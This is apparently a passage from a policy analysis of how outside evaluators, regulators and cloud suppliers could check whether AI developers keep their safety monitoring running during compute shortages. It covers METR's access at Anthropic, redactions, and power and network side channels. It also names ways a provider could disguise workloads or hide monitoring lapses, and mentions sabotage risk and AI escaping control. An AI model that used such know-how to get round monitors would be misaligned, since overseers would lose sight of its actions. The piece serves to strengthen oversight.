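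In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

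None of the announced agreements mentions safety capacity during a shortage. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, because employee-like access would presumably let METR's team ask which groups lost access to chips in a busy week. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of monitoring but haven't settled its scope, so they could still add a surge drill. Reviewers on a six-week project would see a shortage only if one happened during that time.

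Repeated reviews would be more useful for spotting a decline. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including how the companies monitor them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. If METR asked all four companies for the same coverage and waiting-time figures each time, it could compare a quiet month with a busy one.

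Outside evaluators run short of capacity too. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Evaluators checking monitoring during a shortage will need their own reserve of compute, preferably one the company can't take back.

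### What METR learned at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how much inside access can reveal. The work began before the October arrangement and is separate from it. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

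METR saw Anthropic's compute data and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider without that data could have guessed that Anthropic was just using more chips. Access also helped METR discount informal Slack polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

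METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A similar judgement about monitoring, such as "coverage is probably below the promised level", would be very useful in a shortage.

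But readers can check little of this for themselves because of the redactions mentioned earlier. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down.

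In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the danger.

That is a good argument for hiding training methods but a much weaker one for hiding monitoring data, because a rival learns almost nothing about building a better model from knowing that Anthropic reviewed 95% of alerts within four hours.

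The public also has to trust the evaluator. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies supply the access and tokens it uses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The companies also choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has some reason to be lenient, although METR's reports suggest it is willing to publish unwelcome findings.

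### What a cloud supplier can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what the companies that rent out chips know about how customers, such as AI providers, use them. They know from billing records which machines a customer rents and for how long. They also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally don't look at the customer's code or data.

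This is enough to estimate how much compute a customer uses and, for large jobs, to distinguish training from inference. Training a leading model in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the internet. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the electricity drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip and, from five-second recordings, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

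Distinguishing training from inference does not show whether safety work is still running. A monitor that reads conversations runs inference, and so does the model that answers customers. If a provider's safety team uses 460 reserved chips to search a month of old records, the supplier sees 460 chips running inference. It would see much the same if the sales team had taken the chips to summarise documents for a bank. Safety research is no easier to identify, because it uses both training and inference.

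Network traffic might help, because customers' answers go out to the internet and the results of a search mostly don't. But a provider could send the answers out through its other machines. Even telling training from other work is harder when someone wants to mislead. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), three detection rules misclassified five kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97% of recordings. One of the five was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts.

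Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could declare what they are running so that suppliers can check the declaration against their own measurements. For safety capacity, a supplier could confirm that the reserved chips exist and were busy on the day of a drill, and an evaluator inside the provider could confirm what the chips were running, so that each would catch lies the other might miss.

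Some chips also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can certify which program ran there without revealing the data. A provider could in principle use it to prove that an approved monitor had read a certain amount of traffic. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in production. A certificate wouldn't show whether anyone acted on the monitor's warnings.

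Supplier checks are weakest where the supplier and the provider are close partners or, as at Google, the same company. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

### What to keep secret, and when to report

The best reason for secrecy about monitoring is security. A provider that announces it is checking only 60% of dangerous traffic tells attackers when to strike. Details of a monitor's blind spots are dangerous for longer, until the provider fixes them. Customers' privacy is another good reason, though checks that use counts, timestamps and planted cases avoid most of that problem. Companies also worry that evaluators will leak secrets to rivals.

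Cotra argues for publishing evidence because the methods for judging whether AI might escape human control are so unsettled that nobody can develop good standards from opaque judgements. For monitoring, her argument applies mostly to detection rates, which depend heavily on the tests an auditor chooses. Other researchers need to see at least some retired tests to judge whether they were too easy. An auditor can confirm the share of traffic checked without publishing much, since measuring it is closer to simple counting.

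The disagreement becomes smaller if different people learn different things at different times. A regulator and an evaluator inside the company could hear about a fall in monitoring immediately, and the public could hear after the provider has recovered. An outsider can check whether withholding information is justified. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions.

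A reporting duty could work like this:

1. The provider states minimum levels for the share of high-risk traffic it checks, the longest wait for review and the detection rate on planted cases. An outside evaluator confirms that they match its performance in normal months.
2. If coverage or waiting time stays below its minimum for four hours, the provider notifies the regulator and the evaluator within a day.
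3. The notice gives the cause, the amount of unchecked traffic and any compute that the provider moved to other work.
4. The provider keeps the unchecked records until it has reviewed them.
5. It publishes a summary within 90 days, leaving out weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed.
6. It announces any reduction in the minimum levels before the reduction takes effect.

This reporting duty would begin when the protection fails, even if nobody knows of any harm, whereas deadlines under incident-reporting laws generally begin after something has gone wrong.

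The detection rate needs a slower trigger because it comes from a sample. Suppose the true rate is 90%, the minimum is 85% and the evaluator plants 100 cases a day. By chance alone, the daily result would fall below the minimum on about 4% of days, or roughly once a month. A weekly result from 700 cases would almost never cause a false alarm and would almost certainly reveal a fall to 80%.

A provider might set its minimum levels low to avoid reporting, so an evaluator has to compare them with normal months. It might also hide a failure if every notice brought a fine, so the law could leave honest, prompt notices unpunished and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. Even then, the law would rely partly on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account, and thezvi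 thinks the dismissals could discourage others from sharing information with outside evaluators. The reporting duty should therefore let staff report a fall in monitoring directly to the regulator, without asking the company first.
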